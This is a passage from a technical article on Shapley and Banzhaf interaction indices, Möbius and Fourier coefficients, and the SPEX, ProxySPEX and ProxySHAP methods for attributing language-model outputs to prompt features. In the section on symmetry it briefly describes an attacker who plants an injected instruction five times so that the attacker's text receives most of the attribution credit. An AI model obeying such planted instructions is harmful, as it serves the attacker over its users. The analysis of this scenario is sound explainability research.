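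Greene's eight genotypes can represent the eight subsets of a prompt's three features if we read "mutated" as "present". Feature 3 changes the output by +13 when added first, −5 when added after feature 1 alone, +14 after feature 2 alone, and −7 after both. It comes first in a third of the orders, last in another third, second after feature 1 in a sixth, and second after feature 2 in a sixth. Its Shapley value, the average change over all orders, is therefore (13 − 7)/3 + (−5 + 14)/6 = 3.5.

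The same number follows from the Möbius coefficients, which measure each interaction from the fully masked prompt. As Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, explain, the Shapley value splits every interaction equally among its members:

φ(i) = m(i) + 1/2 of every pair term with i + 1/3 of every three-way term with i + ...

For the three features this gives

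- φ(1) = −23 + (1 − 18)/2 − 3/3 = −32.5
- φ(2) = 15 + (1 + 1)/2 − 3/3 = 15
- φ(3) = 13 + (−18 + 1)/2 − 3/3 = 3.5

The total is −14, which is the change from 100 to 86.

Equal splitting hides the interactions. The two redundant French words and the two words of "green hand" each have a Shapley value of 3, the same as two unrelated words that each add 3 to the log-odds. "Never" and "fails" both get zero because their positive and negative effects cancel. Bordt and von Luxburg conclude more generally that nobody can tell from Shapley values alone whether a model adds up separate effects or relies on complex interactions.

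### Averaging the interaction contrast

The indices for groups start from the discrete derivative, which measures the interaction within a group S when a set T of other features is present and the rest are masked:

Δ(S, T) = the sum of (−1)^(|S| − |L|) v(T ∪ L) over all subsets L of S

For a single feature, this is its effect in the context T. For a pair, it is the interaction contrast in that context. If T is empty, it is the Möbius coefficient of S.

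In 1999 Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens proposed two ways to average a group's interaction over contexts. For a group of s features out of n, the Shapley interaction index gives each set T of t other features the weight 1/[(n − s + 1) × C(n − s, t)]. This is equivalent to treating the group as a single feature, restoring it and the other features in a random order, and measuring the interaction when the group is restored. The Banzhaf interaction index gives every set T the same weight, 1/2^(n − s). For single features, the two indices are the Shapley value and the Banzhaf value.

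*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) introduces an index that restores all features separately, including the two in the pair. It measures the pair's interaction when only the features that came before both are present. In the example, the contrast between features 1 and 3 is −18 without feature 2 and −21 with it. The Shapley interaction index glues features 1 and 3 into one block, and feature 2 comes before that block in half of all orders, so the index is −19.5. When the features are restored separately, feature 2 comes before both 1 and 3 in only a third of the orders, so the Shapley-Taylor index is −19.

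Random masking gives a simpler picture of the differences. Suppose an analyst keeps each of the other features with probability x and finds the pair's average contrast at that x. Formulas that Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022) collect in *Faith-Shap* imply that each pair index averages these results over its own range of x:

| Pair index | Weight of each set T of t other features | Values of x | Features 1 and 3 |
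|---|---|---|---|
| Möbius | 1 if T is empty, otherwise 0 | always 0 | −18 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 2 / [n × C(n − 1, t)] | mostly low, density 2(1 − x) | −19 |
| Shapley | 1 / [(n − 1) × C(n − 2, t)] | all equally likely | −19.5 |
| Faith-Shap | 6 (t + 1)! (n − t − 1)! / (n + 1)! | mostly near 1/2, density 6x(1 − x) | −19.5 |
| Banzhaf | 1 / 2^(n − 2) | always 1/2 | −19.5 |

The Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap rows are for explanations that include no interactions larger than pairs. The last three rows agree here because, with only one other feature, they depend just on the average of x, which is 1/2 for each. They can differ with four or more features.

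The choice between the Shapley and Banzhaf values affects which prompts the model is run on. In a prompt of 20 words, the Shapley value of a word places 15% of its weight on contexts that keep at least 17 of the other 19 words. The Banzhaf value places only 0.04% there and concentrates on prompts with about half the words missing. The Shapley value also places 15% on contexts that keep at most two of the other words, so it gives more weight than the Banzhaf value to both nearly intact and nearly empty prompts.

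### Scores for features and pairs that add up

Shapley interaction indices for single features and for pairs do not together add up to the change in output. The single-feature scores are the ordinary Shapley values, which already add up to the whole change. Adding the pair scores counts the interactions again, so the total in the example is −34.5 instead of −14. In several newer methods, the analyst therefore sets a maximum order, such as two, and all the scores are computed jointly.

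One remedy corrects the Shapley interaction index. At order two, it keeps the pair scores and subtracts half of each from both members' Shapley values. Bordt and von Luxburg extend this to any order and call the results n-Shapley Values. Other researchers write n-SII or k-SII. Moving from order n − 1 to order n, the method gives each group of n features its Shapley interaction index, then corrects the score of every smaller group S by adding

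B(n − |S|) × the sum of the indices of all groups of n features that contain S

where B(1) = −1/2, B(2) = 1/6, B(3) = 0 and so on are the Bernoulli numbers. These are exactly the multipliers that keep the total equal to the change in output.

The Shapley-Taylor index instead gives every group below the maximum order its Möbius coefficient and distributes higher-order interactions only among groups of the maximum order. The name refers to the Taylor series, which approximates a function from its derivatives at one point and puts the remainder in a final term.

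Faith-Shap uses the scores to predict the output. When the features in S are present and the rest are masked, the prediction is v(∅) plus the scores of all single features and permitted groups inside S. Tsai and colleagues choose the scores that minimise the weighted squared error over all masked prompts, while requiring exact predictions for the full and the fully masked prompt. Every other prompt, with s of the n features present, gets a weight proportional to 1/[C(n, s) × s × (n − s)]. They applied this to BERT, an older language model, on film reviews. In "I have Never forgot this movie", "Never" and "forgot" each had a negative score, but the pair scored +0.818.

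If every masked prompt has the same weight and no prediction has to be exact, the result is the Faith-Banzhaf index, and the constant is also free to vary.

| Index | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 3 | 2 and 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | −32.5 | 15 | 3.5 | −0.5 | −19.5 | −0.5 | −34.5 |
| Banzhaf interaction | −32.25 | 15.25 | 3.75 | −0.5 | −19.5 | −0.5 | −33.75 |
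| Shapley-Taylor | −23 | 15 | 13 | 0 | −19 | 0 | −14 |
| n-SII | −22.5 | 15.5 | 13.5 | −0.5 | −19.5 | −0.5 | −14 |
| Faith-Shap | −22.5 | 15.5 | 13.5 | −0.5 | −19.5 | −0.5 | −14 |
| Faith-Banzhaf | −22.25 | 15.75 | 13.75 | −0.5 | −19.5 | −0.5 | −13.25 |

For the same model and prompt, Faith-Shap gives feature 3 a score of 3.5 at order one and 13.5 at order two. The order-one score is the Shapley value, which includes half of the negative interaction between features 1 and 3. Order two scores that pair separately, so feature 3's own score no longer includes that half. A single feature's score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the maximum order.

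### Where the higher-order interactions go

Each of these scores is a weighted sum of Möbius coefficients. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) lists the weights for most of the indices. At order two, the general formulas reduce to the shares below, which show how much of an interaction among t features (t ≥ 2) goes to each feature and each pair of features in it.

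| Index | Share for each feature | Share for each pair | Four-way example: feature | Four-way example: pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | 1/t | 1/(t − 1) | 3 | 4 |
| Banzhaf interaction | 1/2^(t − 1) | 1/2^(t − 2) | 1.5 | 3 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 2/[t(t − 1)] | 0 | 2 |
| n-SII | 1/t − 1/2 | 1/(t − 1) | −3 | 4 |
| Faith-Shap | −2(t − 2)/[t(t + 1)] | 6/[t(t + 1)] | −2.4 | 3.6 |
| Faith-Banzhaf | −(t − 2)/2^(t − 1) | 1/2^(t − 2) | −3 | 3 |

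For t = 2, the last four indices assign the whole interaction to the pair and nothing to its members. So if a prompt has no interactions among three or more features, all four equal the Möbius coefficients. Bordt and von Luxburg prove the corresponding result for n-SII, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap at any order. The methods differ only in how they handle interactions too large for the explanation to list.

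In the four-way example, the log-odds of an answer are +6 when four particular words are all present and −6 otherwise, so the only interaction is a four-way one of size 12. The Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices, which agreed on every pair in the three-feature prompt, now give each pair 4 and 3 respectively. Both scores fall between the pair's contrast in the fully masked prompt, which is zero, and its contrast in the full prompt, which is 12.

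The negative scores for single features are easy to misread. Restoring a word in this prompt never lowers the log-odds, but Faith-Shap gives each word −2.4. The six pair scores add up to 21.6, which is 9.6 too much, and the negative single-word scores cancel the excess. A developer who deleted a word because of its negative score would move the log-odds from +6 to −6.

### Counterparts in genetics and epidemiology

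Geneticists already use several of these quantities under other names. The Banzhaf interaction index is the average interaction over all genetic backgrounds, so it is a rescaled Walsh coefficient. Kang and colleagues define their Fourier coefficients as averages over all masked prompts. Multiplying the coefficient for a group of s features by 2^s and adjusting its sign gives the group's Banzhaf index. Faith-Banzhaf at order two is the regression with pairwise terms that Poelwijk and colleagues derived from the same transform. For Greene's data, its scores are identical to those in the regression column, including the constant of 99.625.

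With only two factors, there are no other features to average over, so every pair index equals the interaction contrast. If v is the risk ratio, that contrast is the RERI, which is 27.2 for smoking and asbestos. Epidemiologists don't divide the interaction between the two factors. In the data from Hilt and colleagues, lung cancer risk is higher by 43.9 cases per 1,000 in people with both exposures than in people with neither. Smoking alone accounts for 8.4 of these cases, asbestos alone for 5.6 and the interaction for 29.9. Shapley values would split the interaction equally, giving 23.35 to smoking and 20.55 to asbestos, and a reader could no longer see that most of the excess requires both.

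With three factors, the indices can disagree about the sign of a pairwise interaction. In the study of Greek women by Katsoulis and colleagues, the pairwise RERIs, which are Möbius coefficients, were slightly negative, while the three-way term was +1.98, though very uncertain. The Shapley or Banzhaf interaction index adds half of the three-way term to each pairwise RERI, which gives +0.69, +0.76 and +0.74. The same estimates show mild antagonism among women without the third risk factor, and synergy on average over women with and without it.

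### Is efficiency worth having?

Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues (2024), who present *shapiq*, a software package that computes many of these indices, note that machine-learning researchers usually prefer Shapley to Banzhaf values because Shapley values are efficient, meaning that they add up to a fixed total. Tsai and colleagues argue that scores without this property can become unintuitive. Dhamdhere and colleagues give the extreme case of a majority vote among n features. The output is always 0 or 1, but the sum of the Shapley interaction indices of all groups grows in magnitude without limit as n increases, and its sign alternates.

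Efficiency guarantees exact predictions only for the full prompt and the fully masked one, which nobody sends to a model. It can make predictions for other prompts worse. In the four-way example, the squared errors over all 16 masked prompts add up to 45 for Faith-Banzhaf, 84 for Faith-Shap, 96 for n-SII and 168 for Shapley-Taylor. Predicting log-odds of −6 every time would give 144. Shapley-Taylor does worse than that mainly because, when three of the four words are present, it predicts a probability of 50% (log-odds of 0) instead of the true 0.25%.

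This comparison favours Faith-Banzhaf because it measures the error that Faith-Banzhaf minimises. The test by Kang and colleagues also favours it, because they score explanations by their R² on random masks. On film reviews, high-order Faith-Banzhaf indices came close to Kang and colleagues' own method.

A more basic objection is that the effects of interventions can overlap, so they don't have to add up to the joint effect. Among people with both exposures, removing smoking would prevent 38.3 cases per 1,000 and removing asbestos 35.5. The Shapley values of 23.35 and 20.55 add up to the joint effect, but neither is the number of cases that removing one exposure would prevent. Efficiency makes sense when there is something to divide, as when a company pays the people who supplied its training data, but not when a developer is deciding which sentence to delete.

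The Banzhaf value satisfies a different condition, 2-efficiency, which means that if an analyst merges two features into one, the merged feature's value is the sum of the two original values. In the example, features 1 and 2 have Banzhaf values of −32.25 and 15.25, and merging them gives −17. Their Shapley values add up to −17.5, but the merged feature's Shapley value is also −17. 2-efficiency matters for prompts because the division into tokens, words or phrases is partly arbitrary. But merging two features can still change the values of the others, and feature 3's value drops to 3 under both methods after the merger.

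### Linearity and the output scale

Linearity makes each score a fixed weighted sum of outputs, so the case for linearity depends on whether adding outputs makes sense. It makes sense for probabilities because their sum over many conversations is the expected number of harmful answers, and a developer can add up a phrase's scores to see how much it contributed to that number. The sum of log-odds across conversations has no such interpretation.

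Linearity also helps compare two answers. Chen and Guo explain why a model prefers one class to a second by subtracting the Shapley values for the second class's probability from those for the first's. With log-probabilities, the same subtraction gives the Shapley values for log(p(A)/p(B)), the quantity that avoids spurious interactions when there are several possible answers.

But linearity does not help anyone choose a scale, and the choice can change which feature ranks highest. In a prompt with three features, suppose the log-odds are −6 with only feature 1 present and −9 with only feature 2. If feature 3 is also present, they are 0 with feature 1 and +1 with feature 2. The Shapley value of feature 1 minus that of feature 2 is the average of the two differences, whatever the other outputs are:

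- in log-odds: [(−6 + 9) + (0 − 1)]/2 = +1
- in probability: [(0.0025 − 0.0001) + (0.500 − 0.731)]/2 = −0.11

So feature 1 is more important on one scale and feature 2 on the other. The ranking of leave-one-out scores cannot change this way, because it depends only on which masked prompt has the lowest output. Averaging over contexts makes the ranking depend on the scale, because the scale determines how much a change in one context counts relative to a change in another.

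### Symmetry and dummy features

Symmetry gives interchangeable features equal credit, so repeating an instruction can increase the credit its source receives. Sengupta and colleagues imagine an attacker who plants an instruction five times. Suppose the user's prompt already contains it once and any one copy is enough to produce the behavior. Each of the six copies then gets a sixth of the total Shapley value, so the attacker's text gets five times as much credit as the user's. This split depends on how the analyst defines features, because treating the attacker's text as one feature gives each side half.

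The dummy axiom applies to the value function, which differs from the model. Suppose a classifier responds only to the word "York", and the analyst replaces masked words with likely guesses based on the remaining words. When "York" is masked and "New" is present, the guess will often be "York", so "New" raises the output even though the classifier ignores it. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) finds that the Shapley-Taylor index gives zero to a feature the model ignores if the substitutes are drawn independently of the remaining features, but not if they depend on them. Bordt and von Luxburg report a similar limit for additive models. Shapley values recover each feature's separate effect when the substitutes are drawn independently of the remaining features, but when the substitutes depend on them, this is guaranteed only if the features themselves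 are statistically independent.

### The dispute over a fifth axiom

For single features, only the Shapley value satisfies the four axioms. For groups, many indices satisfy all four, so each proposal adds a requirement. Grabisch and Roubens gave up efficiency and used a recursive axiom, under which the interaction between features 1 and 3 is the Shapley value of feature 1 with feature 3 always present, minus its value with feature 3 always masked. In the example this is −42 − (−22.5) = −19.5. Dhamdhere and colleagues kept efficiency and required that no interaction contribute to the score of a smaller group, unless that group is already of the maximum order. Tsai and colleagues consider both of these axioms less natural than the original four, and instead require the scores to be the best fit under some weighting of the masked prompts. Choosing an index therefore means choosing an axiom,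 which a proof of uniqueness cannot settle.

Advocates of each index cite examples in which a rival index looks wrong. Dhamdhere and colleagues consider an output x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + c·x₁x₂x₃, where each x is 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise. The Shapley interaction index gives each pair c/2, a total of 1.5c for an interaction of size c, while Shapley-Taylor gives each pair c/3. They add that subtracting the inflated pair scores from the Shapley values leaves 1 − c/3 for each feature, which is negative if c exceeds 3. The correct figure is (1 + c/3) − c/2 = 1 − c/6, which is negative only if c exceeds 6. Their objection still holds, because a feature whose own effect is 1 can get a negative score.

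Their example of a majority vote among three features is less convincing. They find it unexpected that each pair has a Shapley interaction index of zero, since any two features can decide the vote. But a pair's contrast is +1 when the third feature is absent, because the vote then needs both, and −1 when it is present, because either is then enough. Zero is the correct average. Shapley-Taylor gives 1/3 because it gives twice as much weight to the case where the third feature is absent. They also call the three-way score of −2 unintuitive, but it is the change in the pair's contrast from +1 to −1.

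Tsai and colleagues criticise Shapley-Taylor with the example of 11 people working on a task that requires at least two. Each person contributes one unit, and each pair reduces output by 0.1 units on average because the two may fail to cooperate. Faith-Shap assigns 0.95 to each person and −0.091 to each pair, close to these figures. Shapley-Taylor assigns 0 to each person and +0.1 to each pair. If the loss per pair rises to 0.2, all Shapley-Taylor scores are zero, although teams of two to ten still produce something. Zero is correct for someone working alone, but it poorly describes what people contribute to most teams. Judging each sentence of a prompt mainly by its effect in an almost empty prompt would be the same mistake.

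### Criticisms of Shapley explanations

Critics have complained more generally that such explanations are not robust and do not give users the understanding they want. Bordt and von Luxburg reply that people first need to know precisely what the values measure, and they do not claim that Shapley values suit every model. They also point out that Shapley values depend only on the model's outputs for masked versions of an input, so they do not describe how the model behaves near that input, as is commonly believed. The Shapley value of "strong" compares the sentence with and without that word, so it does not show what would happen if the company had reported "solid" earnings.

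They also question whether a model with many interactions is necessarily hard to explain. They measured the average interaction order of different kinds of classifier on several data sets. It was very high for nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label a case from the most similar known cases. Such a classifier is easy to explain by showing those cases, while a list of its interactions would be long and unhelpful.

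Chen and Guo defend Shapley values by testing them against what experts expect. They prove, for example, that if a word raises the score in every context, its Shapley value cannot be negative. This doesn't favour Shapley values over the Banzhaf value or leave-one-out, because any average of a word's effects has the same property. The result also doesn't cover words such as "never", which can raise or lower the score depending on context. Nor does it hold for every method that adds pair scores, as the −2.4 for each word in the four-way example shows.

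### Choosing an index

| Question | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| What happens if someone deletes one or two words from this prompt? | The measured change in output, with the interaction contrast in the full prompt |
| Which combinations are enough to change the output of a bare prompt? | Möbius coefficients |
| How do two features interact on average when about half the others are masked? | Banzhaf interaction index |
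| How do they interact on average over all masking rates? | Shapley interaction index |
| How much of the total change should each feature and pair get? | Faith-Shap, or n-SII |
| Which short formula best predicts the output on randomly masked prompts? | Faith-Banzhaf |

Plain Shapley values are adequate when interactions are weak, but the values alone cannot show whether the interactions are weak. Shapley-Taylor is best kept for cases where the bare prompt is a meaningful starting point, such as a question to which the analyst adds optional hints.

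Before choosing an index, an analyst can measure a pair's interaction contrast twice, once with every other feature masked and once with every other feature present. This takes eight runs, however long the prompt is. The two contrasts differ in Greene's data (−18 and −21) and in the four-way example (0 and 12). When they differ, the pair's interaction depends on the rest of the prompt, and different indices can give it different scores. Reporting both contrasts is then better than relying on a single index.

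## Finding the interactions that matter among many features

Measuring every pair of features in a 100-feature prompt against the full prompt takes 5,051 runs: one with nothing masked, 100 with one feature masked and 4,950 with two. Including groups of three brings the total to 166,751 runs, and going up to groups of five brings it to about 79 million. Finding the larger interactions therefore requires assumptions about where they are. Geneticists, who may start with half a million variants, have this problem even with pairs.

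### Searching the genome

Half a million genetic variants form 125 billion pairs. A computer can test them all, but at the usual 5% significance level about six billion pairs would pass by chance. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests, so a pair passes only if its p-value is below 4 × 10⁻¹³. Few real interactions are strong enough to pass. An interaction contrast combines four averages, each from about a quarter of the data, so its standard error is at least twice that of a single variant's effect. Measuring an interaction as precisely as a single effect therefore takes at least four times as many people.

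In 1995 Benjamini and Hochberg proposed the less strict goal of limiting the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among those reported. To keep it below 10% for 4,950 pairs, the analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank r at which the p-value is at most 0.1 × r/4,950, and reports the first r pairs. If 40 pairs qualify, the weakest can have a p-value of up to 0.0008, compared with 0.00001 under a Bonferroni correction at the 5% level, and on average no more than about four of the 40 are false. The guarantee holds if the tests are independent or positively dependent in a certain sense, which may not be true of interaction tests that share a feature. A later version by Benjamini and Yekutieli works under any dependence, but makes the thresholds about nine times stricter for 4,950 tests.

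An analyst needs significance tests when sampling answers from a language model, or when estimating an average interaction from a random selection of masked prompts. One contrast in one prompt needs no test if the analyst reads exact probabilities from the model, because the result involves no randomness.

Many geneticists first keep only the variants that affect the trait on their own, which reduces the number of tests. With 1,000 variants left, there are 499,500 pairs to test instead of 125 billion. But this filter discards pure interactions, in which neither variant has an average effect. In the exclusive-or between "never" and "fails", each word shifts the log-odds by +6 or −6 depending on the other. If the analyst keeps each word half the time, both average effects are zero and the filter drops both words. If the analyst keeps each word 70% of the time, the average effect is 6 × 0.7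 − 6 × 0.3 = 2.4, and the filter can keep both. A conjunction such as "green hand" is easier to find, because each word has an average effect of 3 even when the analyst keeps each word half the time.

Another approach, the marginal epistasis test that Crawford and colleagues published in 2017, estimates how much of the variation in a trait comes from one variant's pairwise interactions with all the others combined. This takes one test per variant, so 500,000 in all, and does not require the variant to have an effect of its own. A positive result does not identify the variant's partner, so the researcher then has to look for it.

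In a simpler version for prompts, the analyst masks one feature in many random contexts and records how much the output changes each time. If the outputs are exact and the change varies at all, as it does for site 3 in Greene's data, the feature interacts with at least one other feature.

### False epistasis from unmeasured variants

In 2014 Hemani and colleagues reported in *Nature* that 501 pairs of common genetic variants interacted to affect the activity of 238 genes, based on blood samples from 846 people. Thirty of the interactions passed a strict test in two other groups of people. Later that year Wood and colleagues examined the reported interactions in 450 people whose whole genomes were available. They also replicated many of the interactions, but in each case a single third variant explained all of the apparent interaction.

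Hemani and colleagues had measured only some variants. People inherit nearby variants together, so two measured variants combined can predict an unmeasured third better than either does alone. If the third variant has an additive effect, the first two appear to interact. Replication in other groups did not expose the error because those groups had inherited similar combinations of variants. Hemani and colleagues retracted the paper in 2021, after finding that an unmeasured variant with a large effect could also produce false interactions between variants that people do not inherit together.

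The same thing can occur when an analyst studies prompts that users happened to write. Suppose a model refuses 90% of emails that contain a certain legal warning and 10% of all others. The warning appears in half the emails that contain both "invoice" and "overdue", and in no others. The refusal rate is then 10% with neither word, 10% with either alone and 50% with both. The interaction contrast is +40 percentage points, although neither word has any effect. The legal warning here corresponds to the unmeasured variant.

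Masking the two words in a given email leaves the warning in place, so the refusal rate stays the same and the contrast is zero. Replacing the masked words with guesses based on the surrounding text removes this protection, because the guesses reintroduce the correlations.

### Designed experiments and aliasing

For a few features, the analyst can run every combination, which statisticians call a full factorial design. This takes 32 runs for five features and 1,024 for ten, and every run contributes to every estimate. A fractional factorial design runs only some of the combinations, but this causes aliasing, where two effects become impossible to tell apart.

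Greene's eight values show how. Suppose an analyst runs only the four combinations with an odd number of features present:

| Features present | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 77 | 115 | 113 | 86 |

In these four runs, the average effect of feature 2 appears to be (115 + 86)/2 − (77 + 113)/2 = 5.5. The correct average over all eight combinations is 15.25. The estimate is wrong because feature 2 is present exactly when features 1 and 3 are both present or both absent, so its effect is mixed with their interaction. The error of −9.75 is half of −19.5, the average interaction between features 1 and 3.

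The other four combinations have values of 100, 93, 72 and 129, which give an effect of 25 for feature 2, an error of +9.75. Averaging 5.5 and 25 gives the correct 15.25, and subtracting 25 from 5.5 gives the interaction of −19.5. Statisticians call this second set of runs a fold-over. When they can run only one fraction, they choose one that mixes single effects with high-order interactions, which they expect to be small.

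### Fifteen prompt components in 21 runs

A factorial design does not suit every prompt. With 15 optional instructions, the average prompt in a full factorial would contain seven or eight of them, and models follow instructions less reliably when there are many. Xie, Lekivetz and Deng (2026), in *TCARD*, therefore required every prompt to contain exactly three. They tested designs of 21 of the 455 possible prompts on Llama 3.1 8B, and scored each prompt on the same 200 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark.

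The algorithm swaps components between prompts until each component appears about equally often and each pair appears together about equally often. Because each prompt has a fixed number of components, adding one always means dropping another, so the data show only how components compare with one another.

The design cannot measure interactions. Each prompt contains three pairs, so the 21 prompts cover at most 63 of the 105 possible pairs. Xie and colleagues cite interactions between components as a reason prompts are hard to design, but their analysis estimates only the effects of individual components. Any interactions distort those estimates through aliasing.

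The harmful components were easy to find. All three designs that Xie and colleagues had tuned with a small pilot study identified the instructions to set up equations and to organize the information in a table as harmful. The researchers then tested each design's predictions on new problems, where the model scored about 83% with no added instructions. For eight of the nine designs, combining the three components with the worst estimates lowered accuracy by 4.2 to 7.1 percentage points. The exception was the design whose selected components best fit its own 21 results, with an R² of 0.91.

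It was much less clear which components helped. The best predicted combination raised accuracy by 1.8 points with a standard error of 1.6, and a design made of random prompts did as well as one of the tuned designs, at 1.1 points. None of these gains is clearly different from zero. Xie and colleagues dismiss the random design's result as luck, because its screening data gave little reason to trust it.

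### SPEX: aliasing on purpose

Kang and colleagues use aliasing as a search tool. Their method, SPEX, assumes that interactions are sparse, meaning that only a few of the 2ⁿ Fourier (Walsh) coefficients are large. For 100 features and the settings they mainly use, it works as follows:

1. The program draws eight random sets of features. Starting from one masking pattern, it applies every combination of the eight sets, and each set flips its members between present and masked. This gives 2⁸ = 256 patterns, which form a fractional factorial.
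2. The analyst runs the model on all 256, and the program transforms the outputs into 256 totals. Each total is the sum of a different share of the 2¹⁰⁰ coefficients. Because most coefficients are close to zero, a single large one dominates many of the totals.
3. To identify the interaction behind a total, the analyst repeats the 256 runs 40 times, each time with a different fixed set of features flipped in every pattern. The total changes sign if that set contains an odd number of the interaction's features, as in the fold-over.
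4. The program works out from the 40 signs which features belong to the interaction, estimates its coefficient and subtracts it from the data.
5. The whole procedure uses three independent collections of random sets. Subtracting an interaction found in one collection can leave another interaction alone in a total elsewhere, so the program repeats the search until it finds nothing new.

If 100 interactions matter and fall into the totals at random, each has about a 68% chance of being alone in its total in any one collection, and a 97% chance of being alone in at least one of three. The three collections take 3 × 256 × 41 = 31,488 runs.

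The sets in step 3 come from a BCH code, an error-correcting code that lets a receiver recover a message when some of its bits are wrong. In SPEX, the message is the list of features in an interaction, and the smaller coefficients in the same total cause the errors. With these settings, the basic decoder succeeds if the number of features plus the number of wrong signs is at most five, so it can tolerate three wrong signs for a pair but none for a group of five. Kang and colleagues add a second decoder that gives less weight to doubtful signs and can correct more errors.

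The program searches for Fourier coefficients because small errors in the outputs remain small after the transform. An earlier algorithm by some of the same researchers searched for Möbius coefficients and failed in practice because it amplified noise. The program can convert the Fourier coefficients into Möbius coefficients or any of the Shapley indices afterwards.

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews rated by DistilBERT, a small language model, and on two sets of questions answered by Llama 3.2 3B. DROP questions require counting, adding or sorting facts in a passage, and HotpotQA questions require combining sentences from several Wikipedia articles. The table gives faithfulness, measured as R² on random masks. The exhaustive method is Faith-Banzhaf at the highest order the researchers could compute.

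| Data | Features | Best single-feature method | Exhaustive method | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 8–15 words | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Film reviews | 32–63 words | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Film reviews | 1,024–2,047 words | 0.59 | too slow | 0.71 |
| DROP | 32–63 words | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| DROP | 512–1,023 words | 0.48 | too slow | 0.55 |
| HotpotQA | 8–15 sentences | 0.38 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
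| HotpotQA | 32–63 sentences | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 sentences | 0.53 | too slow | 0.63 |

On short prompts, an exhaustive method does about as well as SPEX. SPEX is most useful on long prompts, where it is the only method in the table that can include interactions. However, its advantage over single-feature scores is smaller on long prompts than on short ones, and it leaves 45% of the variance unexplained on the longest DROP passages.

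Some evidence also suggests that the interactions SPEX finds are meaningful. In a HotpotQA prompt of 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction consisted of the three sentences that human annotators marked as necessary for the answer. On the altered trolley problem, SPEX gave negative scores for Llama 3.2 3B to many words in the last sentence, which is about not having stretched. Removing that sentence raised the model's accuracy from 11.8% to 20.8%, although the sentence should have made the correct answer more obvious.

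SPEX resembles the methods that geneticists use for proteins, but Kang and colleagues derived it from a fast algorithm for sparse Walsh–Hadamard transforms that Li and colleagues published in 2014. The SPEX paper cites work on protein language models only as evidence of sparsity. Kannan Ramchandran, who worked on both the 2014 algorithm and SPEX, also helped develop Epistatic Net, a 2021 method that encourages neural networks trained on protein data to have sparse Walsh coefficients.

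### ProxySPEX: learning the interactions with trees

Butler and colleagues reduce the number of runs by also assuming hierarchy, meaning that when a group of features has a large Fourier coefficient, its subgroups usually do too. In their method, ProxySPEX, the analyst applies ordinary random masks that keep each feature half the time, runs the model on the masked prompts, and trains gradient-boosted trees to predict its outputs.

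A decision tree predicts a number by checking features one after another. Each tree in the sequence corrects the errors of those before it. One tree is enough for "green hand". If "green" is masked, the tree predicts log-odds of −3. If "green" is present, it checks "hand" and predicts 3 if "hand" is present and −3 if it is masked.

The program can read the Fourier coefficients directly from the tree, working upwards from the final predictions. At each check it takes half the sum and half the difference of the two branches. The "hand" check has a prediction of −3 when the word is masked and 3 when it is present, so its constant is 0 and its coefficient for "hand" is (−3 − 3)/2 = −3. Combining this with the other branch at the "green" check gives

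- constant: (−3 + 0)/2 = −1.5
- "green": (−3 − 0)/2 = −1.5
- "hand": (0 − 3)/2 = −1.5
- "green" and "hand" together: (0 + 3)/2 = 1.5

The last coefficient is a quarter of the interaction contrast, which is 6. ProxySPEX adds up the coefficients of all the trees, keeps the largest ones and can then re-estimate them by regression. About 200 coefficients were enough for the film reviews and captioned images that Butler and colleagues tested.

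For those two kinds of data, ProxySPEX matched the faithfulness of SPEX with about a tenth of the runs. Training the trees takes time, so the total saving was smaller, about threefold for the reviews and fivefold for the images. Across these data and the two sets of questions, it was also 15% to 25% more faithful on average than a regression with single features only. (The paper names Llama 3 models with 8 billion parameters in one place and 3 billion in another, so it is unclear which one answered the questions.)

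Butler and colleagues also used the interactions to choose which features to remove. Removing features chosen this way changed the output over 20% more than removing those chosen with single-feature scores. The team did the same with 96 attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B, using 5,000 random combinations, and could remove more heads for the same loss of accuracy.

The cost of each method grows differently with the length of the prompt:

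| Method | Runs for 100 features | Runs for 1,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair, masked from the full prompt | 5,051 | 500,501 |
| SPEX, with the settings above | 31,488 | 43,008 |
| ProxySPEX, at the budgets tested | 1,329–5,315 | 19,932–79,726 |

At 100 features, an exhaustive scan of pairs takes no more model calls than a ProxySPEX analysis with a large sampling budget. The scan measures each pair's interaction exactly, but only with all the other features present, and it misses interactions among larger groups. The scan is impractical at 1,000 features. With n features, the number of calls grows in proportion to n log₂ n for ProxySPEX but only to about log n for SPEX, so ProxySPEX does not always need fewer calls than SPEX on very long prompts.

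### ProxySHAP: correcting the trees

The interactions from ProxySPEX describe the trees, and the trees may be wrong about the model. ProxySHAP, by Thies and colleagues, starts the same way but adds a correction based on the linearity of the indices:

index of the model = index of the trees + index of (model − trees)

The first part is exact. Thies and colleagues derived a formula that computes Shapley, Banzhaf and several other indices directly from the trees' leaves. Computing these indices through Fourier coefficients can require up to 4ᵈ coefficients for a tree of depth d, and the new formula was usually between two and more than ten thousand times faster.

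The second part is an estimate from the trees' errors on the masked prompts. The program multiplies each error by a positive or negative weight and averages the results. If no weight is zero and the analyst runs every possible mask, the correction makes the result exact. With fewer runs it can add more noise than it removes. For Shapley interactions of order k ≥ 2, Thies and colleagues proved that the variance of such an estimate is at most proportional to

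M² × nᵏ⁻¹ / N

where M is the largest absolute value of the quantity being averaged, n the number of features and N the number of runs. With 100 features, nᵏ⁻¹ is 100 for pairs and 10,000 for groups of three. For single features, log n takes its place.

The bound cannot be improved in general, which can be proved using a model whose output never changes. All its interactions are zero, but the estimate still varies because the positive and negative weights in a random sample do not cancel exactly. Fitting the trees first helps by reducing M, because the trees' errors are usually much smaller than the model's outputs.

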